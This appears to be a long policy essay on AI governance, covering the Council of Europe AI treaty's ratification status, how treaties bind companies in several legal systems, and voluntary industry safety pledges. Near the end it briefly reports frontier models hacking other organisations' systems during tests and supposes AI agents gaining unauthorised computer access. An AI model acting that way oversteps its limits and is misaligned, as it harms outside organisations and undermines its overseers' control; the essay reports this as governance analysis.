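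Companies put up little resistance to the treaty because they expected it to change little for them. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica took part, as did the International Chamber of Commerce. They wanted a definition of AI in line with the OECD's, which they got, and no obligations that conflicted with the AI Act. According to Hoxtell, they realised early on that the treaty would consist of general principles for governments to interpret and would create no direct duties for companies. American companies expected no new regulation at home as a result, and European ones would have to comply with the AI Act whatever the treaty contained. Private sector attendance at the plenary meetings fell considerably after the negotiators released a consolidated draft in July 2023. Large companies usually attend negotiations that could cost them money, so the drop in attendance is fairly good evidence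 that they expected the treaty to have little effect.

The possibility that the convention would leave out private companies reassured those companies but drew objections from civil society groups. The groups argued that most of the risks to human rights and democracy come from the way private companies design and use AI, and AlgorithmWatch warned that leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal". The groups were in a weak position to press the point because governments had admitted only states to the drafting group. Governments had also classified the group's documents, so campaigners could not easily consult their own members about the contents.

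The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, agreed with the campaigners. It welcomed the finished draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*.

The negotiators replied that a flexible treaty would attract more countries. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the talks, argued that AI governance had to be "binding yet flexible", letting each state fit the obligations into its own legal system. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU members also preferred wide participation to an ambitious text that few countries would join. This concession was easy for them because the AI Act would apply to companies in their markets either way.

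The convention's flexibility attracted signatures, including from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, which had wanted the weaker clause on companies. Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција* (2026) reports that when North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to the national legal system. But by late October 2026 none of those four governments had ratified. Only the EU had, and it had asked for the stronger clause. So far, the concession does not seem to have been worthwhile. Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under President Trump. A later American government could still do so, and would find the weaker clause easier to accept.

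### One product in Norway, Ukraine and the EU

Three of the treaty's signatories have made the declaration about private companies. The Dutch government publishes the wording of all three declarations in the Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The other signatories can wait until they ratify the treaty to make theirs.

Norway declared that it "shall apply the principles and obligations" of the treaty to the activities of private actors, and attached no conditions. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures" and did not name any. The EU declared that it will apply the principles to private actors "through the implementation of" the AI Act, adding that other EU laws may contribute.

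The EU's declaration is a little narrower than Norway's. It refers to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, but it does not list development. The practical difference may be small, because the treaty already exempts much research and development.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its customers are private employers in Berlin, Oslo and Kyiv. Suppose also that the treaty is in force and that Norway and Ukraine have ratified it without changing their declarations.

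In Berlin, the company has to comply with the AI Act, which classes hiring software as high-risk. The treaty adds no further duties for the company, because the EU has named the Act as its means of keeping the treaty. The treaty does restrain the EU slightly. If EU legislators repealed the Act without a comparable replacement, the EU would be breaking a promise to the other parties. It could avoid this by amending its declaration to adopt "other appropriate measures" instead, but it would have to do so openly.

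In Oslo, the company is already subject to Norwegian law on discrimination and data protection, along with any EU rules on AI that Norway adopts as a member of the European Economic Area. Norway's promise under the treaty is not tied to any particular statute, so if a rejected applicant could find out nothing about how the software had ranked her and had nowhere to complain, Norway would probably have to close that gap. The company would have a new duty once the Norwegian parliament passed the necessary law. The treaty could add more in Norway than in the other two markets.

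In Kyiv, the company has to comply with existing Ukrainian law, and the treaty might add no further duties. Ukraine could issue guidance on hiring software, which the company could ignore. Ukraine would have to report what it had done to the other parties, and they might find the guidance weak, but the company would not be in breach of any legal duty.

If the employer is instead a Ukrainian ministry that hires the company to screen applicants on its behalf, Ukraine must apply all the treaty's principles to the software, as Norway and the EU must. What the treaty requires of the Ukrainian government therefore depends on who the customer is, whereas Norway's obligations are much the same for public and private employers.

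### Why the treaty is not yet in force

On 23 October 2026 the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe members, five other states and the EU. Only the EU had ratified. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов'язкові правила для державних органів*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had completed ratification on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova. The Commission's proposal, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces in part, covered the treaty and the declarations in a single decision, so EU institutions dealt with the choice about companies at the same time as the treaty.

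The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. Its 27 countries do not count either, because the EU signed on their behalf and none of them is listed separately in the table. At least four more signatories therefore have to ratify, including three Council members, such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

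The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after the three-month wait ends, and that wait begins with the fifth ratification. Even if four more governments had ratified on 24 October, the day after the date of the table, the treaty could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027, so it cannot have been in force in early December 2026. The EU has consented to a treaty that does not yet bind anyone, as Britain had with the Vienna Convention during the 1970s.

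The official table shows no ratification by the United Kingdom or Norway and does not list France at all, but some websites misreport the treaty's status. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), in an update dated August 2025, says that the treaty had crossed the ratification threshold and would enter into force on 1 November 2025, and it names all three countries among those that had ratified.

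A government that fears having to regulate companies can choose "other appropriate measures" instead, so that fear doesn't easily explain the delay. The treaty also lets a federal state limit its obligations on subjects that its constitution leaves to its states or provinces, and any party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

The Hungarian business site Portfolio suggested more ordinary reasons in September 2026. Signing a treaty is often easier than getting it through ministries and parliament. North Macedonia, for example, signed before it had analysed what ratification would involve, Meta.mk reported. Portfolio also suggested that governments may be wary of a forum that could gradually narrow their freedom to set their own AI policy, particularly if their competitors are not taking on similar obligations as quickly.

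### Follow-up by the Conference of the Parties

The forum is the Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of all the parties that will begin work once the treaty is in force. It has twelve months to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. Each party must report to it within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public authorities and private actors. If the treaty had entered into force on 1 February 2027, the EU's first report would have been due by February 2029.

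The Conference can make recommendations about how to interpret and apply the treaty, hold public hearings and help parties reach a "friendly settlement" of their disputes. It cannot fine governments or order them to pass laws, and it has no authority over companies. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concluded soon after the negotiations that the treaty had "no proper enforcement regime". The Conference can propose amendments to the treaty, but they take effect only when every party has accepted them, so a single government could block a stricter clause on companies. A government that wants to go further can amend its own declaration without the other parties' consent.

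The reports could still be useful, because a government that has chosen "other appropriate measures" will have to describe them to the other parties and may be embarrassed if it has none. Hoxtell expects the first countries that ratify to set the standard for how detailed the reports are, but points out that a demanding standard could deter countries that are still deciding. For that reason, the parties may well settle for short reports at first.

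Stronger supervision would have to come from within each country. Article 26 requires every party to set up or designate an independent body to oversee compliance, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. Hoxtell doubts that every state will do this, since small ones may lack the money and some larger ones may prefer to do the minimum. National judges could also draw on the treaty when they apply existing human rights law to AI, and the European Court of Human Rights might do so indirectly.

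Meanwhile the Council of Europe has been approaching companies without waiting for ratifications. It has published HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights. In June 2025 it ran a HUDERIA training session for about 100 participants from 30 countries, including some from small and medium-sized businesses. In October 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) announced a cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These arrangements can reach a company sooner than a treaty can, but only if the company agrees to take part.

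Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the Framework Convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio. It is hard law in form because it is a treaty that binds those that join. So far it has been mostly expressive, because governments have been able to show their support for AI regulation based on human rights, and gain some reputation from doing so, while the treaty's institutions have not started work.

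The description fits the treaty well now. If four more signatories ratify, it will fit less well for public authorities, whose use of AI will then be subject to binding rules and an independent overseer. It may keep fitting private companies for much longer, because a party that chooses "other appropriate measures" may be able to meet its binding obligation with a voluntary code.

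## How a treaty duty becomes law inside a country

A government that ratified a treaty containing the sample duty would owe the other parties a far more definite duty than the Framework Convention imposes, but its frontier developers might still owe no duty to anyone. International law generally lets each country decide how to carry out its treaties at home, as Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide written for the US Congress. The domestic effect of ratification therefore depends on the country's constitution.

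### Monist and dualist systems

In a monist system, a ratified treaty can become part of domestic law without any further act of the legislature. In the Netherlands, for example, parliament has to approve most treaties before the government ratifies them, but once the government has published a treaty, courts must apply any provision that is precise enough to bind individuals, even if a Dutch statute conflicts with it.

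In a dualist system, such as the United Kingdom's, international law and domestic law are separate. A treaty does not change anyone's rights or duties within the country until the legislature passes a statute to implement it. Many countries fall between this and a monist system, in which a treaty can take effect without a statute.

A treaty can sometimes bind a company directly. The treaties on international air travel make airlines liable to injured passengers, and courts in the United States and the EU apply those rules as law when passengers sue. This works because the treaties spell out what the airline owes and ordinary courts already have what they need to enforce them.

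The sample duty, by contrast, does not specify which office should receive a developer's report or set a fine for failing to report. A Dutch judge could not create or fund a regulator, or convict a developer of an offence that no law had defined in advance. So even a monist country would usually need a statute to create the offences, the fines and the regulator.

### The United States

American courts enforce only the treaty provisions that they consider self-executing, although the US Constitution's description of treaties as "the supreme Law of the Land" sounds monist. American lawyers use "treaty" only for agreements that the Senate has approved. They call the others executive agreements, although these are also treaties under international law and bind the country equally.

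If the President sent the sample duty to the Senate, the Foreign Relations Committee could decline to act on it. If it reached the floor, two thirds of the senators present would have to consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If all 100 were present, 34 could block it. The Senate can also attach conditions, and the President cannot ratify without accepting them.

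Presidents usually avoid submitting agreements to the Senate as treaties. Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90% of US international agreements have been executive agreements. Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?*, written during President Trump's first term, noted that he had so far sent the Senate only one treaty, a historic low.

A congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary legislation from both houses of Congress, before or after the negotiations. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement this way. The route would suit the sample duty, because one bill could approve the agreement, place the duty on developers and set up a regulator. But this route isn't easy, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Also, no court has held that executive agreements can replace Senate-approved treaties for every purpose.

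A sole executive agreement rests only on the President's own constitutional powers, so Congress does not vote on it. Presidents have used such agreements to settle financial claims with foreign governments. This route is quick but would do little for the sample duty, because regulating companies is mainly Congress's role. Courts have held that on matters within Congress's authority, a federal statute overrides a conflicting sole executive agreement. Such an agreement could help if an existing statute allowed an agency to demand the reports. The export control directive to Anthropic in June 2026 shows that existing powers can be strong, but a power over exports is poorly suited to imposing a general duty to report incidents.

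The executive branch can also sign instruments that do not bind the country. The State Department has reported a multilateral political understanding on the military use of AI as a non-binding instrument that rests on the President's constitutional authority alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). If the United States and China put their incident channel in writing, they may well choose this form. Congress might not see the text promptly. *International Commitments* (2026), by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the State Department had reported 90 of 311 agreements and instruments late, including one about five months after it was concluded.

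#### Medellín and self-executing treaties

Small differences in wording can decide whether a treaty is self-executing. In 1829 the US Supreme Court considered a treaty with Spain which said that certain land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed", and held that Congress had to legislate before the provision could take effect. Four years later the Court looked at the Spanish version, which translated as "shall remain ratified and confirmed", and held that the same provision took effect without legislation.

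The leading modern case is the US Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas convicted José Medellín, a Mexican national, of murder and sentenced him to death without telling him that he could contact his consulate, which a treaty required it to do. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and that they were entitled to have their convictions and sentences reviewed. President George W. Bush then declared in a memorandum that state courts would give effect to that judgment.

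The Supreme Court held that neither the judgment nor the memorandum bound Texas, which executed Medellín that August. The UN Charter provides that each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the Court read this as a promise that the political branches would act in the future. It held that a treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress implements it, or if the treaty conveys an intention to be self-executing and the United States ratifies it on that basis. The President cannot alone turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law, because that is Congress's job.

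The sample duty would almost certainly fail this test, because "Each state must make frontier developers report" is also a promise of future government action. A drafter could instead write "frontier developers shall report", but the Senate could still consent on the condition that the clause is not self-executing. Lower courts have also suggested that treaty provisions creating criminal liability need legislation, and have held that a treaty alone does not allow the government to spend public money. A President who had ratified the sample duty could not order OpenAI to obey it based on the treaty alone.

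No court has decided whether Congress would have to pass the law needed to carry out a treaty. In 1796 Alexander Hamilton argued that the House of Representatives was obliged to fund a treaty with Britain, while James Madison replied that the House would then have no will of its own. If Congress refused to pass the law, the United States would be in breach of the treaty, but nobody could sue Congress to make it legislate.

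#### Missouri v. Holland and the power of Congress

A treaty might increase Congress's power to legislate. Two federal courts struck down early laws protecting migratory birds because they intruded on powers the Constitution reserves to the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new statute to carry it out. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld the statute, reasoning that if a treaty is valid, Congress can pass the laws needed to implement it, even on subjects that might otherwise belong to the states.

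For AI this is probably a fallback argument, since Congress could base a reporting law on its power over interstate commerce. It might matter more in the dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Some judges and scholars have criticised the decision. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court did not overrule it but read a treaty-implementing statute narrowly to protect the states' traditional role. A treaty that is not self-executing would leave California's and New York's AI laws in force until Congress acted.

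An American developer would thus have no duty until a federal statute, or an agency rule made under it, took effect. A third of the Senate could block a treaty that needs Senate approval, and either house of Congress could block the statute. A later Congress could also repeal the statute, but the country would then be in breach of the treaty.

### The United Kingdom

British ministers negotiate and ratify treaties. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, they must normally lay a treaty before both Houses of Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If neither House votes against ratification in that time, they can ratify it. Parliament does not have to debate the treaty or vote on it.

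If the unelected House of Lords objects to a treaty, the government can still ratify it after laying a statement of its reasons before Parliament. The House of Commons has more power. If it objects, the minister's statement starts another 21 sitting days in which it can object again, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty*, a guide to its procedure. The 2010 Act lets a minister repeat the statement, so the Commons could hold up a treaty indefinitely by voting against it every time. But the government usually has a majority in the Commons and controls most of its timetable. In exceptional cases, a minister can also decide to ratify a treaty without laying it before Parliament, according to UK Parliament's *Treaties subject to the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 Clocks*.

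A treaty does not change private rights and duties in British law without legislation, so the sample duty would need an Act of Parliament, and MPs could amend or defeat the bill. Parliament has much less power over ratification. *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, an opinion article in PoliticsHome, calls the country "an outlier internationally" for giving its legislature so little say, which is fair as a description of ratification. The Chagos Islands agreement that prompted the article also needed an implementing bill.

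British governments generally try to have the necessary law in place before they ratify a treaty, so that they don't immediately breach it. A company might therefore have to comply before the treaty bound the United Kingdom internationally. A company's duty can also start after the treaty binds the country, because many Acts let ministers choose when particular sections take effect. A developer in London would have no duty to report until the relevant section came into force, even if Parliament had passed the Act a year earlier.

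### The European Union

Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows the EU to make treaties itself where, for instance, the EU treaties provide for it or an agreement is likely to affect common EU rules. For an agreement like the sample duty, national ministers in the Council would authorise negotiations, and the Commission would normally conduct them. Once the European Parliament had consented, the Council would conclude the agreement, usually by a qualified majority. The EU ratified the Framework Convention this way.

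The Parliament could therefore block the sample duty, as could enough governments in the Council. The EU's Court of Justice could also stop it if an EU institution or a member state asked for the Court's opinion. If the Court found the agreement incompatible with the EU treaties, the EU could not join unless the agreement or those treaties were changed.

The division of powers between the EU and its member states might add more vetoes. Only the EU can make an agreement to the extent that the agreement would affect common EU rules, and the AI Act already provides common rules on AI. But national security remains the responsibility of each member state. If the outside evaluators entered laboratories doing defence work, member governments would probably insist on joining the agreement themselves. It would then be a mixed agreement, which each member state has to approve under its own constitution.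 In 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia was able to hold up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada because the Belgian government could not sign without the region's consent.

Once the EU has concluded an agreement, Article 216 makes it binding on the EU institutions and the member states, but does not mention companies. The agreement also becomes part of EU law when it enters into force, as in a monist system, but a person can rely on a provision in court only if it has direct effect. Under the Court of Justice's ruling in *Demirel* (1987), a provision has direct effect if it contains a clear and precise obligation that does not depend on any later measure, and if the purpose and nature of the agreement allow people to rely on it in court.

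The sample duty would probably not have direct effect because, although "within 72 hours" is precise, "each state must make" plainly depends on a later measure. The EU would therefore have to put the duty into legislation. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies to companies in all 27 EU countries without national statutes repeating its rules. EU legislators could amend the AI Act or pass a new regulation. A developer would first be bound on the date the new provision began to apply, which could be well after the law entered into force.

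### China

In China, the State Council, the central government, negotiates and concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises most of the legislature's powers between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify the important ones. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, these include any treaty that conflicts with Chinese statutes. The State Council can approve less important agreements itself. A treaty containing the sample duty would probably go to the Standing Committee, which has the formal power to reject it. In practice, Communist Party leaders would have settled the matter before the vote.

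China's constitution does not specify where treaties rank in domestic law, so it is neither clearly monist nor clearly dualist. Some Chinese statutes require courts to apply treaties in particular fields, and judges apply them in commercial disputes with a foreign element. China generally relies on domestic rules to impose regulatory duties. Its 2023 Foreign Relations Law requires the state to take appropriate measures to implement the treaties it has joined.

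The National People's Congress could pass a law for the sample duty, but it might not need to. The State Council can issue regulations, and ministries and agencies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can issue measures under existing laws. A developer would first be bound when one of these took effect. An agency can move faster than a legislature, so China might get from ratification to a working duty sooner than the others could. Penalties are harder to create this way, because only a law can create a crime, and where no higher rule applies, a ministry can set only warnings, public criticism and limited fines.

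### What vague wording leaves to legislators and agencies

Even if all four governments ratified the sample duty and wanted to carry it out, each would have to decide what counts as a "serious incident", because the treaty does not define the term. One legislature might include any case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to someone else's computers. Another might copy the term into a statute and leave the definition to an agency, which might count only incidents that cause deaths or very large losses. A breach like the one at Hugging Face could then be reportable in one country but not the other, and both governments could claim to have kept the treaty.

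Each stage passes discretion to the next. Negotiators who cannot agree on a threshold leave it to legislators, who may also disagree and leave it to an agency. The agency often depends on developers for technical knowledge, so companies can have considerable influence over a duty that governments thought they had settled. In the United States, judges also have discretion, because since 2024 they have decided for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation.

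The Framework Convention shows that little of a treaty duty may remain after this process. Eight of the jurisdictions covered by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) had negotiated or signed the convention. The study found that this gave none of them an obligation specific to general-purpose AI, the kind of model that frontier developers build, because the convention's rules on risk cover AI systems in general. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes the convention's obligations as principles for domestic law to implement.

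Some vagueness is useful because a definition fixed in a 2026 treaty might not cover what goes wrong in 2029, and amending a treaty can take years. Negotiators could put the 72 hours and a minimum list of incidents in the treaty, and let the parties update a technical annex by majority vote. National agencies could then add to the list but not shorten it.

The choice of verb also determines how much a government must do. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It, proposes to stop the development of superintelligent AI. It would require each party to "prohibit and prevent" such development within its borders. A government can prohibit development by passing a law, but preventing it seems to require actually stopping it, which a government cannot guarantee when private actors do the work.

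### What the seabed judges expected of a state

An international court has considered how much a treaty requires a state to do to control a private company. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company can mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it and the International Seabed Authority gives it a contract. As Anton, Makgill and Payne explain in *Seabed Mining*, the authority's governing council asked the court how far a sponsoring state is liable if its contractor causes harm. The question mattered most to small states such as Nauru, which wanted to sponsor a company but could not pay for a major accident.

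In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) unanimously found that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a sponsoring state a "responsibility to ensure" that its contractor follows the rules. Treaty rules bind only the states that accept them, and the judges described this responsibility as a mechanism for making those rules effective for contractors through domestic law.

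The duty to "ensure" required a state "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost", but not to succeed every time. This is a due diligence duty, and the judges held that it becomes stricter as an activity becomes riskier. It can also change over time, because measures that were once good enough may fall short in light of new scientific or technological knowledge.

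The judges said the state must have laws and regulations, along with administrative measures to make companies comply, which may include actively supervising the contractor. These laws and measures must be in force for as long as the contractor has its contract, and the state should keep them under review.

A private agreement with the company is not enough to meet the state's treaty duty, because outsiders may never see the agreement. They therefore cannot easily check whether the state has met its duty, and they cannot invoke the agreement against the state. The state can choose its own measures, but it must do so reasonably and in good faith, and a failure to act reasonably can be challenged before the chamber.

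A state that has done all this is not liable for the damage, even if the contractor cannot pay for it. The judges recognised that victims might then go uncompensated and suggested that the Seabed Authority consider setting up a trust fund. A state that fails in its own duty breaks international law even if there is no damage, and it can be liable for any damage that results from the failure.

If an AI treaty used the same wording, a government that passed a reporting law, funded inspectors and checked developers' records would not be in breach merely because one developer hid an incident. A government that had only a memorandum of understanding in which its developers promised to report would be in breach from the start. A government might also be in breach if it wrote its rules for chatbots and never revised them after developers began running hundreds of autonomous agents.

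The analogy with seabed mining has limits. The chamber's opinion was advisory, and its rejection of contracts as a way to comply relied heavily on an annex that expressly requires "laws and regulations". The Framework Convention has no such requirement for private actors. A seabed contractor also needs a state sponsor before it can start work, so the state can make obedience a condition of sponsorship. AI developers generally do not need a sponsor to train a model. A licensing law would give a government similar leverage, but the government would have to pass it first. The easiest lesson to apply is to require "laws and regulations" in an AI treaty, which would rule out compliance by private agreement.

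### Whether the treaty or the law should come first

Some people want governments to agree on a treaty and then legislate. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer written while the Council of Europe was considering its options, argued that a convention would push states to pass national laws urgently and would create a level playing field across borders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals, found that people who want AI thresholds and regulations mainly propose enforcing them through treaties. The most far-reaching of these proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), calls for the United States and China to lead a group of countries in limiting the size of AI training runs, which goes well beyond what either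 country's law now requires.

The best reason to agree on a treaty before passing domestic law is competition. A government may be unwilling to burden its own developers while foreign ones face no similar rules, and a treaty can cover both at once. Treaties have sometimes come first in practice. The migratory bird treaty gave Congress a power that lower courts had denied it, and the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, a year before Congress passed the implementing act.

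The opposing view is that states rarely accept a treaty that runs ahead of their own law. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made an influential argument that supports this view in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* Other scholars had observed that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and colleagues agreed that compliance was high, but thought this was often because states write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

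By this measure, the sample duty would be shallow for a country that already required reports within 72 hours and admitted evaluators. That country could ratify at once and comply perfectly without changing anything. The same duty would be deep for a country with no AI law, which would have much more reason to stay out.

The Framework Convention fits this pattern so far. The EU ratified with the AI Act already in place, while the United States, which had no general AI law when it signed, has not ratified. But one ratification is very little evidence, and it does not show whether the treaty changed what the EU would have done anyway. Many signatories have not ratified even though the treaty requires little of them, so a lack of domestic law cannot be the only reason.

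American politics makes the treaty-first route look even harder. An article in Lawfare argued that the United States should watch closely for unintended consequences in any agreement that might limit American AI. Thirty-four senators who shared that view could block a treaty that needs Senate approval.

Domestic law seems likely to come first for most duties on companies, at least in the countries where the leading developers are based. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting domestic regulation with risk assessments before large training runs, while developing an international agency and an agreement on advanced chips in stages. A treaty could still add a good deal to existing laws by bringing in countries that had none and making it a breach of international law for any party to repeal its own.

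A legislature worried about competitors could pass the sample duty without waiting for the treaty, and make the duty's start date depend on other named countries passing the same rule.

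## Company pledges where no law applies

A government that does not want to wait for a treaty or statute can ask companies for pledges. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, has done this under both President Biden and President Trump. Like other soft law, pledges can be ready quickly, but a company can usually break one without violating any law.

### The White House commitments of 2023

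In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to have outsiders do the same. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, guard their model weights, and publish what their models could and could not do. They intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

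Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". The White House created no way to monitor what the companies did, so there was no such test. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leader had promised nothing about its next release. In September the White House changed the text to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

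Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, outside researchers Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 companies on each, counting only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

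Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep. All 16 earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway for marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The average score for watermarking audio and images was 92%, but half the companies got full marks because they made no models that generate either.

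Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be correct, because no company met all three indicators. Even if the other five companies had each met two, the average would have been only 20.8%.

A company that scored zero for securing its weights may have had good defences and sensible reasons not to publish the details. A point can also mislead. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since nobody recorded what the companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six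 months after making a pledge, explaining what they did to keep it.

### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers made more demanding promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, to the British and South Korean governments. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), they pledged to red-team their models, secure the weights and publish frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Such a framework is a company policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

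The Seoul signatories have a fairly good record of publishing safety frameworks. Only four companies had a framework in September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation group METR, counts twelve, and notes that four more companies have joined the original sixteen signatories. The Seoul pledge probably contributed to the increase, although the EU and California were preparing rules that require such frameworks at the same time. Many companies were late or left things out. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracked the February deadline, found that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

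The frameworks commit companies to less than one might expect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is high, and the researchers describe it as aspirational. It may be more useful to compare each company with what the twelve already do collectively. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from any of the frameworks would have scored 54%.

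Companies lost many marks for loose wording. They often wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, and some would measure their own risks against their competitors', which could let the whole industry loosen its precautions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken its promise unless they know what it promised to do at a given level of danger.

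Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than inspecting their practices, so a company could score well with a policy that nobody follows, or badly despite having careful engineers. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit, and disclose that it helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Readers may want to discount that score a little.

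The latest tracker, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public sources and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators, choosing their own weights. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and these grades depend heavily on the judgement of a few people, so a gap of half a grade means little.

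It also found, independently of its grades, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. This was the most demanding promise in the frameworks. Downs and colleagues argued that states mostly comply with treaties that require little of them, and companies seem to treat pledges in much the same way.

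### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Trump administration began with a voluntary scheme, ordered by the president on 2 June 2026, under which the government examines frontier models before release. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The administration kept the review framework confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter asking the president to release it, since the public could hardly judge the framework without reading it.

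By 29 September, several developers had admitted that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. That day, Trump hosted more than 30 technology executives at the White House. Six of them, representing Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Six weeks later, Microsoft signed the Paris Call but Google and Meta did not, so neither list covers the whole industry.

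The Accord fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
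2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else and ensures that the company acts on them.

The first layer is broader than many earlier pledges because it starts at training, before release. The fourth could matter most in practice, because an internal team can't do much about executives who ignore it, but directors can overrule or replace them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

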